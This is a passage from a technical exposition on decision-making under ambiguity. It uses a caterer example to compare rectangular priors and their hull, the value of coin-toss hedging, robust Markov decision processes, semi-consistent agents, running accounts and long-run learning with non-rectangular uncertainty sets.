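Suppose the reward is fixed, the agent tosses a fresh coin in each of n episodes and sees every result, and it learns the reward only at the end. In Epstein and Schneider's framework, agents know what they have received at each point. The caterer doesn't, so we have to treat the unseen rewards as a single total that arrives when the caterer learns the client's taste. Past dinners still count toward that total, so the caterer has no reason to abandon alternation halfway.

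Under the hull, the probability of r1 may depend on the whole list of tosses. After a list with K heads, the total is K under r1 and n − K under r2. For each list, the worst prior assigns probability 1 to the reward with the smaller total. The fresh coin is therefore worth E[min(K, n − K)], which is its expected after-the-toss value. This is 0 for one toss but 46.0 for a hundred, so repetition restores most of the hedge. It makes no difference whether the agent sees the tosses one by one or all together, because their probabilities are known.

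The agent loses even less if q ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6. Each extra head or tail beyond an even split then lowers the worst case by only a fifth as much, so a hundred tosses are worth 49.2 instead of 46.0.

Under the hull, tossing a single coin for all hundred dinners is worth 0, because whichever way the coin lands, the total is 0 under one of the two rewards, and the belief about the reward can depend on the coin. Alternation is still worth 50, as it was under the original priors, because it gives a total of 50 under both rewards and so no belief can lower its value. The hull removes hedges in which different branches of the tree make up for each other, but alternation makes up for its bad dinners within every branch.

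Tossing a fresh coin for every dinner loses value only because it usually leaves unequal numbers of fish and meat dinners. A random plan that avoids this imbalance loses nothing. Suppose the caterer tosses a coin for each of the first fifty dinners, then repeats the list with the dishes swapped, serving meat wherever the coin chose fish. However the coins land, there are exactly fifty fish dinners, so this plan is also worth 50.

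If the reward may change after each toss, repetition can't help. In each episode, the agent tosses, sees the result and acts before the reward is revealed. Under the hull, each reward may depend on everything before it, including that episode's toss. The worst prior makes every toss wrong, so the total is worth 0 for every n.

The result changes again if the agent learns the toss and the reward together, as when an assistant tosses the coin, cooks the dish and only then reports both. The agent then never holds a bet on one action alone, and its beliefs about each toss and reward already treat them as independent. The table gives the value of each schedule for a hundred dinners under the hull that fits the information structure.

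| Reward | What the agent learns, and when | Fresh coin | Single coin | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Tosses during the series, reward at the end | 46.0 | 0 | 50 |
| Fixed | Tosses and reward together at the end | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changing | In each episode, first the toss, then the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing | In each episode, toss and reward together | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the reward can change, the hull gives the same values as the two adversaries described earlier. If the toss is revealed before the reward, the matching adversary is the one that sees the action before it picks the reward. If the toss and the reward are revealed together, it is the one that knows the past but not the current toss.

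Under a rectangular set, the value of the caterer's coin therefore depends on who learns what, and when. For the same client and dinners, it can be anything from 0 to 50. According to Ceron and Vergopoulos, Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a sensible theory of updating shouldn't work only for selected information structures and give no answer when they change slightly. Taking the hull answers part of this objection, because every set of priors has a hull for every information structure. But the resulting values still depend on details that may seem irrelevant, such as whether the assistant reports the toss before or after dinner.

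### Rectangularity beyond maxmin

Other models of ambiguity aversion face the same choice. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, derived a more general version of rectangularity that doesn't mention sets of priors. It uses certainty equivalents, which turn an uncertain payoff into the sure amount that the agent values equally. I₀ does this for the agent's whole lifetime utility, seen from the start, while I₊₁ does it for uncertainty that ends in the next period. Generalized rectangularity requires that

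I₀(ξ) = β I₊₁( (1/β) I₀(ξ¹) ),

where ξ is the lifetime utility, β the discount factor and ξ¹ the lifetime utility as it looks after the first piece of news. The agent must get the same answer whether it evaluates everything at once or first evaluates what follows each possible piece of news and then evaluates those results. For a single prior this is the law of iterated expectations. For maxmin the factors of β cancel, and Marinacci and colleagues prove that the condition is then equivalent to Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity.

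The model has infinitely many periods. The agent faces the same ambiguity in each one and can't learn from the past, as if it drew from a new urn every time. A further assumption is that one plan is at least as good as another if its whole stream of payoffs is at least as good in every state. Beliefs and attitudes about the next period then determine everything else, because exactly one I₀ satisfies the equation for each suitable I₊₁. When I₀ has no explicit formula, one can compute it numerically by repeated approximation.

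The condition rules out models in which the agent's aversion to ambiguity depends on how well off it is, so adding the same sure amount of utility to every outcome never changes how the agent ranks its options. In the smooth model, discussed earlier with the doctor's many patients, the formula must then be exponential, given a technical assumption. An agent with variational preferences considers all priors but adds a penalty for implausible ones before taking the minimum. Generalized rectangularity holds for these preferences if the penalty for a prior equals the discounted penalty for its one-step-ahead belief plus the expected penalty for what it implies after each piece of news.

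The same step-by-step evaluation shows that the coin's loss of value isn't peculiar to maxmin. Take a smooth agent that thinks r1 and r2 equally likely to be the true reward and has an exponential aversion of strength 2. It values a certain action, a1 or a2, at

−(1/2) × ln( (1 + e^−2) / 2 ) = 0.28.

The coin is worth 0.5 when evaluated all at once, because its expected reward is 1/2 under both candidates. It is worth 0.28 when evaluated step by step with the coin seen first, which is the average of its values after heads and after tails. A hundred fresh tosses are worth 46.3, close to the maxmin figure. So the coin loses all its advantage over a single action in one episode but regains most of it over many episodes, under either model.

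### The hull in Markov decision processes

Programs that plan under uncertainty can end up using a hull even if nobody chose it. The standard method for a Markov decision process is Bellman's recursion, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow. The robust version also takes the worst candidate reward at each step, but it does so separately for each state, so it can use different candidates in different states.

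A set of candidate reward functions is s-rectangular if each state's possible rewards can combine freely with those of the other states. It is sa-rectangular if the rewards for different actions in the same state can also combine freely. Gadot and colleagues proved that when the set isn't s-rectangular, the robust recursion converges to the solution for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it, which is a more pessimistic problem than the one the designer posed.

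The caterer with a fish kitchen and a meat kitchen shows how large the difference can be. For a client who eats one of the two dishes, the best mix guaranteed 4.74 at γ = 0.9. The hull adds a client who eats neither, so the recursion gives every policy the same value, 0. If the caterer can also serve a safe dish worth 0.1 in either town, the optimal policy under the recursion is to serve it forever, for a total of 1.

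| Candidate rewards | One kitchen, two dishes | Two kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2 only | 5 | 4.74 |
| s-rectangular hull | 5 | 0 |
| sa-rectangular hull | 0 | 0 |

With a single kitchen, both dishes are actions in the same state, so the s-rectangular hull adds nothing and the fresh coin keeps its full value. The sa-rectangular hull adds the client who likes neither dish, which makes the coin worthless. Switching from s-rectangularity to sa-rectangularity thus has the same effect on the coin as learning the toss before the reward instead of together with it.

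Errors in a best guess at the reward give a similar result. With p = 2, 100 states, one action in each, and γ = 0.9, spreading visits evenly over all the states reduces Gadot and colleagues' penalty on concentrated visits from 10α to α. The hull gives every state its own budget of α, which makes the penalty 10α however the agent spreads its visits, so hedging across states no longer gains anything, as in the table.

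Grand-Clément shows that, when the transition probabilities are unknown, the recursion gives the right value for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set of possible transitions is s-rectangular, apart from points that never matter for a worst case. Equivalently, whatever losses one assigns to the transitions, some single member of the set must be worst in every state at once. The two kitchens fail the corresponding test for rewards, since r2 is worst in the fish kitchen and r1 in the meat kitchen.

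A related theorem concerns uniformly optimal policies, which are best from every starting state. If a set of transitions is convex, closed and bounded, such a policy exists for every reward and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set must be sa-rectangular, again up to points that never matter.

These theorems cover only methods that must work for every possible reward function, so a particular problem may still be solvable without rectangularity. Grand-Clément notes that several non-rectangular models remain easy to solve when rewards don't depend on the next state. When only the reward is unknown, the linear program finds the best mix directly, so the agent doesn't need rectangularity to compute its policy. But there may still be no policy that is best from every starting state.

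One of his examples with unknown rewards shows why. The agent acts once, in state s0 or s1, and an unknown number t between 0 and 1 determines the rewards:

| State | a1 pays | a2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 − t | −1 |
| s1 | 0 | 2t − 1 |

In s0 the agent should take a1. If it knows it will start in s1, it should take a1 there too, for a guarantee of 0. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take a1 and a2 with equal probability in s1. A high t is then bad for the agent in s0 and good in s1, so the two cases hedge each other, and its guarantee rises from 0 to 1/4.

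The starting state acts as a coin toss here. Before learning the state, the agent wants to randomize in s1. Once it knows it is in s1, it no longer wants to, because s0 is no longer possible. The hull lets t take a different value in each state. The agent then takes a1 in both states, which is best from any start but guarantees 0 instead of 1/4.

### Possible laws and the priors behind a choice

Epstein and Schneider anticipate the objection that the hull contains beliefs nobody holds. They distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its preferences. An agent may be sure that the urn has 30 red balls and still choose as if it held the larger set of priors, because its preferences also reflect how it reasons, in this case by backward induction. The hull is the smallest enlargement that allows such reasoning.

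They apply this to a set of laws within a certain distance of a reference law, as is common in economic models of robustness. The set isn't rectangular, so they replace it with its hull. They know of no intuitively appealing choice that this replacement would contradict, but admit they can't prove that none exists.

Ceron and Vergopoulos turned the defence into axioms. Their agent has objective information, given as a set of priors, and objectively prefers one option to another if the first is better under every prior in the set. The agent's actual preferences must follow the objective ones for bets that end in the next period. Otherwise they must be cautious, which broadly means that the agent chooses an unambiguous option unless the objective information supports the ambiguous one after some piece of news. Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that these requirements, with some standard assumptions,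 give a maxmin agent whose priors are exactly the hull. They describe the result as a kind of sophistication, because the agent takes its future preferences into account when forming its present ones.

In the coin example, the toss is worth 1/2 and the safe action a0 is worth 0.49 under every original prior, yet the agent with the hull takes a0. Ceron and Vergopoulos accept that their agent can choose an action that is worse under every original prior, but reply that this objection won't convince someone who regards dynamic consistency as essential to rationality.

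But the agent may reject the toss even when it would not be tempted to change its mind afterwards. Suppose a0 is possible only if the caterer orders the vegetables before tossing. A caterer with the original priors who tosses without ordering them would follow the result, because a0 is no longer available, and the toss would guarantee 1/2. A caterer with the hull still orders the vegetables instead of tossing, because dynamic consistency applies to the ranking of all plans, including those that are no longer available.

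The same difference appears when someone offers to enforce a plan. In the three-colour urn, an agent with the original priors that foresees switching to red would give up as much as 1/6 to be bound to "blue or green". An agent with the hull would give up nothing, since it considers that bet worse anyway. The hull is therefore a poor guide to the value of a commitment device. This limits where the model should be used but isn't an error in it, since Epstein and Schneider intend it for situations where complete commitment isn't possible.

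Epstein and Schneider themselves use the three-colour urn to show that dynamic consistency can be problematic. They find the original preference for "blue or green" intuitive, but the hull reverses it. The problem arises, they say, when the agent has intuitions about bets that will remain uncertain after the next piece of news, and its one-step-ahead beliefs can't express those intuitions. They argue that beliefs about the next step are the natural starting point in many models in economics and finance, and that dynamic consistency is appealing without qualification in those models.

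By this test, the coin is a problematic case when the reward is fixed. The caterer knows that the client's taste doesn't depend on the toss. This knowledge links what may follow heads to what may follow tails, but one-step-ahead beliefs can't represent such a link, so the hull discards it. The defence is more convincing for a reward that changes, if something in the world might respond to each toss before the reward is settled. An opponent who watches the coin could make every toss wrong, so an agent that faces one should value the coin at 0. If the client made up their mind years ago, the caterer would need some other reason to value it at 0.

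## Keeping to a plan without rectangular priors

The most direct way for an agent to keep its original priors and still carry out its hedge is to commit at the start to a whole policy that it can't change later. The policy can still react to events. For example, a caterer can commit to "alternate, but serve only meat if the client ever sends back the fish". Grand-Clément's robust Markov decision processes assume this kind of commitment, because the adversary picks the worst case after the agent has chosen a complete policy.

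Commitment preserves the value every schedule had before the toss, but something has to enforce the commitment. A program that computes its policy once and then follows it is committed automatically, while a person may need an assistant or a contract. A committed agent also can't respond to anything it failed to foresee, such as a new dish that every client would like.

### A running account

The agent that dropped "a1, then a2" after the first episode did so because it ignored the reward it had already earned. It can avoid this mistake by keeping a running account, a record of its total so far under each candidate reward. If the account stands at T1 under r1 and T2 under r2, the agent chooses the rest of its policy to maximize

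min(T1 + expected future reward under r1, T2 + expected future reward under r2).

If the agent takes a1 in the first of two episodes, its total reward so far is 1 under r1 and 0 under r2. Taking a2 next brings both totals to 1. This is more than it could guarantee by tossing a coin or repeating a1, so it keeps to its plan.

Now suppose the agent chooses its first action by a fair coin toss.

| First toss | Account (r1, r2) | Best second action | Final total (r1, r2) |
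|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, so a1 | 1, 0 | a2 | 1, 1 |
| Tails, so a2 | 0, 1 | a1 | 1, 1 |

The agent stops tossing after the first episode because the other action now guarantees more than a second toss would. Calculated before the first toss, the value of tossing separately in each episode is also 1. With the account, the agent gets the same value without the variance.

Over a hundred dinners, a caterer with an account can keep tossing a coin until one dish has been served 50 times, then serve the other dish at all the remaining dinners, of which there are about eight on average. The total is exactly 50 under either reward, compared with an expected worst case of 46.0 when the caterer tosses a coin for every dinner. Procrastination does no harm either, because a caterer who keeps putting off the meat has to start serving it at the 51st dinner.

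An agent with an account never has a reason to abandon a deterministic plan. The past totals match what it expected, so it repeats its original calculation with some of the numbers filled in. It can have a reason to abandon a plan that uses a coin toss, because the account records what it earned after heads but not what it would have earned after tails. In a single episode, the account is still empty when the coin lands, so the agent ignores the result and chooses a0, as before.

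In a long series, this weakness affects at most one dinner. Suppose a safe dish is worth 0.1. The consistent planner who forgot past dinners and reconsidered after every toss served it a hundred times, for a total of 10. If the same planner keeps an account of past dinners, they alternate and get 50. With 99 dinners, the planner alternates for 98 and serves the safe dish once, which guarantees 49.1. A caterer who could commit to a coin toss for the remaining dinner would guarantee 49.5.

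To keep an account, the agent must know what each past action earned under each candidate, on a common scale. In a Markov decision process, the account also becomes part of the state, so planning gets harder with every additional candidate. The account doesn't help when the agent changes its mind because of new information. In the three-colour urn, the agent hasn't earned anything yet when it learns that the ball isn't green, so it still switches to red.

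### Semi-consistency

Bade proposes a "semi-consistent" agent, which keeps to its plans after a signal about the world but ignores coin flips. Bade proves that such an agent randomizes only among plans that are optimal without a coin. With one dinner and only a1 and a2 available, both plans are worth 0 and therefore optimal, so the agent may toss between them. If a0 is also available, it is the only optimal plan, however small its reward. If a0 is worth 0.01, the agent therefore takes it and gives up the 0.5 that tossing between a1 and a2 would guarantee.

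Over a hundred dinners, the agent loses much less by being semi-consistent. If we treat each list of a hundred dishes as one plan, the optimal plans are the lists with 50 fish and 50 meat dinners, each of which guarantees 50. The agent may choose among these by lottery, since it is content with whichever one it draws. It won't toss a fresh coin for every dinner, because that would produce an unbalanced list about 92% of the time.

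Bade also gives an example in which all the ambiguity comes from a signal. Two states of the world are equally likely. One action pays 21 in the first state and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe action pays 10 in both. With probability 0.7, the signal reveals the state. Otherwise it leaves the agent knowing only that each state has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

After the unclear signal, each risky action guarantees only 7, so the semi-consistent agent takes the safe one, which guarantees 10. This choice reveals its ambiguity aversion, because an agent with a single prior would value at least one risky action at 10.5 or more and so would not take the safe one. The semi-consistent agent's overall guarantee is 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 10 = 17.7. An agent that could commit to tossing a coin after the unclear signal would guarantee 17.85, which is 0.15 more.

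Bade mentions two ways for an agent to keep to its plan after a signal. One restricts which signals the agent may receive, as rectangular sets do. The other, developed by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, lets the agent's later preferences depend on its plan. A caterer who planned to serve fish would then still prefer fish after the unreliable neighbour says "meat".

Preferences that depend on the plan could also keep the agent to its plan of following the coin. After the toss, the agent could act as if r1 and r2 were equally likely. After heads, a1 would then be worth 1/2, which is more than a0's 0.49. But the agent preferred a0 to a1 before the toss, so a toss that gave it no information about the reward would have reversed its preference. This can't happen to a semi-consistent agent, because a coin toss never changes how it ranks the actions.

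### Protecting only the chosen plan

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, with several coauthors, built a model in which later beliefs depend on the original plan. They adapted it from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even if the model of the system is somewhat wrong. Epstein and Schneider describe its steps roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts with a reference model, its best single guess at the probabilities. It considers every prior within a certain distance of this model, measured by relative entropy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.
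2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case value, and the prior Q* that is worst for that plan.
3. At each later point, it updates both Q* and the reference model on what has happened, and measures the distance between them. It then keeps only those of its original priors that, once updated, are no farther from the reference model than Q* is.

This agent violates full dynamic consistency but satisfies a weaker version that applies only to comparisons with the chosen plan. If another plan will be at least as good as the chosen one whatever the agent learns next, it is at least as good now. So in almost all circumstances, the agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. Its ranking of two other plans may still reverse.

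Epstein and Schneider point out that the model doesn't need a set of priors just to explain why the agent chooses and follows this plan, because an agent with the single prior Q* would choose the same plan. They think the case for the larger set must rest on other evidence, such as how people behave in Ellsberg's experiments.

They also show that the agent's later choices depend on events that did not occur. In their example, a saver plans how much to consume in each period, and the first period brings either event A or event B. A second saver has the same preferences and faces the same prices, except in event B. Suppose A occurs, and both savers have the same wealth and face the same prices from then on. They still make different choices, because their different plans for B led them to different priors. With a rectangular set of priors, their choices would be the same.

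This seems odd in a saver, but a caterer who sticks to the result of a coin toss does something similar. The caterer serves fish after heads because tails would have led to meat.

### Does the hedge reveal ambiguity aversion?

The point about Q* applies well beyond robust control. Even an ambiguity-averse agent chooses as if it had a single prior if it can randomize and commit. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that this includes agents that use a worst-case rule. Bade proved a similar result for dynamically consistent agents that may receive signals.

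Bade's proof is geometric. With two candidate rewards, we can draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected totals under r1 and r2. Because the agent can toss coins, these points form a convex set. A policy that did better than the maxmin policy under both rewards would have a higher guarantee, so no such policy exists. We can therefore draw a straight line through the maxmin policy's point, with every policy on or below the line and every point that is better under both rewards above it. The slope of the line gives a weight for each reward, and an agent that uses these weights as its prior can't improve on the maxmin policy.

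In the running example, the line is x + y = 1 and the weights are 1/2 each. If a1 instead gives a reward of 3 under r1, the weight on r1 is 1/4. These are the weights of the worst averaged reward found using strong duality.

The same problem arises in markets and games. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) shows that traders who can place limit orders, which set the price at which they will buy or sell, behave like expected-utility maximizers no matter how averse they are to ambiguity. According to Bade, any equilibrium in which dynamically consistent, ambiguity-averse players randomize is also an equilibrium for players who each have a single prior. Some applied models therefore assume dynamic inconsistency so that ambiguity aversion can change their predictions.

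An observer therefore can't infer ambiguity aversion about rewards from a committed agent's coin toss. The agent still needs the maxmin rule, because an agent with the matching single prior would be just as content to take a1 every time. The agent also finds that prior by solving the maxmin problem.

The right prior changes with the stakes, so the agent's choices might seem to show that it isn't acting on a single prior. Suppose a caterer cooks an ordinary dinner and a banquet for the same client, and fish at the banquet is worth 3 under r1. If the caterer hedges each event separately, the chance of fish is 1/2 at the dinner and 1/4 at the banquet. These choices fit only a prior on r1 of 1/2 for the dinner and 1/4 for the banquet.

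| Plan | Fish at the dinner | Fish at the banquet | Total guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge each event separately | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Hedge both together | 0 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Hedging both events together gives a higher guarantee, and a prior of 1/4 on r1 fits both choices. The caterer therefore reveals ambiguity aversion only by planning the events separately, which lowers the guarantee. Kuzmics and colleagues similarly point out that experimental choices that look inconsistent across several problems may be a useful hedge.

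### Starting states and memory

In Markov decision processes without rectangularity, the best policy may depend on where the agent expects to start. In Grand-Clément's example with the unknown number t, a high t is bad for the agent in s0 but makes a2 rewarding in s1. An agent sure to start in s1 therefore takes a1 there, while one equally likely to start in either state chooses a1 or a2 with equal probability.

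Between these cases, the mix changes gradually with w, the probability that the agent starts in s0. If w is at most 2/3, the agent should take a2 in s1 with probability w/(2(1 − w)), which guarantees w/2. As s0 becomes more likely, the agent has more to lose from a high t, so in s1 it more often takes a2, which does better there when t is high.

Grand-Clément also shows that a single policy can be best for every starting state if the agent knows that state in advance. The agent only has to remember where it started and follow the best plan for that state. The conflict arises when the starting state is random and the agent wants to hedge across the possible states.

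An agent does worse by replanning because the best plan depends on the starting state. The caterer in the earlier example has a fish kitchen and a meat kitchen, and starts at the fish kitchen with γ = 0.9. The best plan is to move to the meat kitchen with probability 0.1 each day and then stay there. If the caterer solves the problem again after moving and ignores past dinners, they will want to move back with probability 0.1 each day.

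| How the caterer plans | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Solve once at the start and commit | 4.74 |
| Use no coin: six days of fish, 43 of meat, then fish for good, with a day to move each time | 4.73 |
| Solve afresh every day, ignoring past dinners | 2.89 |

The third caterer never settles in the meat kitchen, so this caterer's total is 6.11 for a client who eats fish but only 2.89 for one who eats meat. The second caterer does almost as well as the first without having to stick to the result of a coin toss, and needs only a running account to keep to the calendar.

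When the transitions are uncertain, the agent may also need memory to learn from what it sees. In Grand-Clément's example with a good and a bad state, a stationary policy guarantees only 2.37 even if the transitions are fixed, while an agent that remembers the first round can guarantee 4.29.

The agent doesn't have to use its memory forever to come close to the best guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps is worth at most γ^H/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is below 0.1 after 44 steps, so the agent can then switch to any stationary policy and lose less than 0.1.

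### Learning in the long run

Without discounting, an agent that acts forever has unlimited time to learn. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) studied agents that know the reward but not the transition probabilities. These probabilities are fixed and belong to a set that need not be rectangular. Non-rectangular sets arise, for example, when patients' responses to treatment depend on shared factors such as genetic background, so changing one probability also changes others. Wang and Si judge a policy by its worst-case long-run average reward per step.

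Regret here is the difference between what the agent would have earned at the best possible long-run average and what it earned. If a policy's expected regret per step goes to zero under every candidate, the policy reaches the best possible average under each one. No other policy can then do better in the worst case, so the policy is optimal by the maxmin rule. The agent doesn't have to know which candidate is the worst. Standard learning algorithms have regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and Wang and Si show how to adapt them to meet this condition.

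Learning doesn't help, however, if the first mistake is irreversible. Suppose one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Every policy has a long-run regret of at least 1/2 per step under at least one of the two candidates, and only a fair coin toss at the start keeps the regret to 1/2 under both. Wang and Si therefore assume that the agent can always travel between the states in some core group, and that it eventually leaves all other states for good.

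Their result doesn't apply to the caterer, who never finds out whether the client liked a dinner. The caterer's worst-case regret is therefore at least 1/2 per dinner, however long the series lasts. An agent can replace hedging with learning only if it observes something that depends on what it is unsure about.

Even when learning works, a policy with the best long-run average may lose a lot of reward. Suppose an agent knows that one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, but takes the worse action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its average reward still approaches 1, but it has lost 1,000 after a million steps and will keep losing more. Wang and Si use a similar example to prove that optimal policies can have arbitrarily poor results before they settle down. In the worst case, learning algorithms also keep falling further behind the guaranteed average, because they never stop exploring.

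Wang and Si call the long-run difference between a policy's total reward and the total at the guaranteed average its transient value, again taking the worst case over the candidates. No policy can raise this value above a certain constant, but they constructed an optimal policy that also keeps it from falling below one. The policy works in stages:

1. The agent starts each stage with the best stationary policy for the worst candidate.
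2. It continually tests whether the transitions it observes fit that candidate.
3. If the test rejects the candidate, the agent uses a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage.
4. Later stages are longer and use stricter tests, so false alarms become rarer.

If the worst candidate is true, the agent earns the guaranteed average, minus the reward lost to rare false alarms. If another candidate is true and allows a higher average, the agent eventually learns to earn more than the guarantee, and the extra reward makes up for what it lost while exploring. If the test can't tell the true candidate from the worst one, the agent still earns the guaranteed average.

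A stricter test delays the switch to learning, but the delay grows slowly. If the probability of a false alarm is at most ρ, the expected time to detect a different candidate grows in proportion to log(1/ρ), so reducing ρ from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles the wait. The constant limits how far the agent falls short of the guarantee, but not how far it falls short of what it could have earned by knowing the true transitions from the start. That second shortfall may keep growing while the agent explores.
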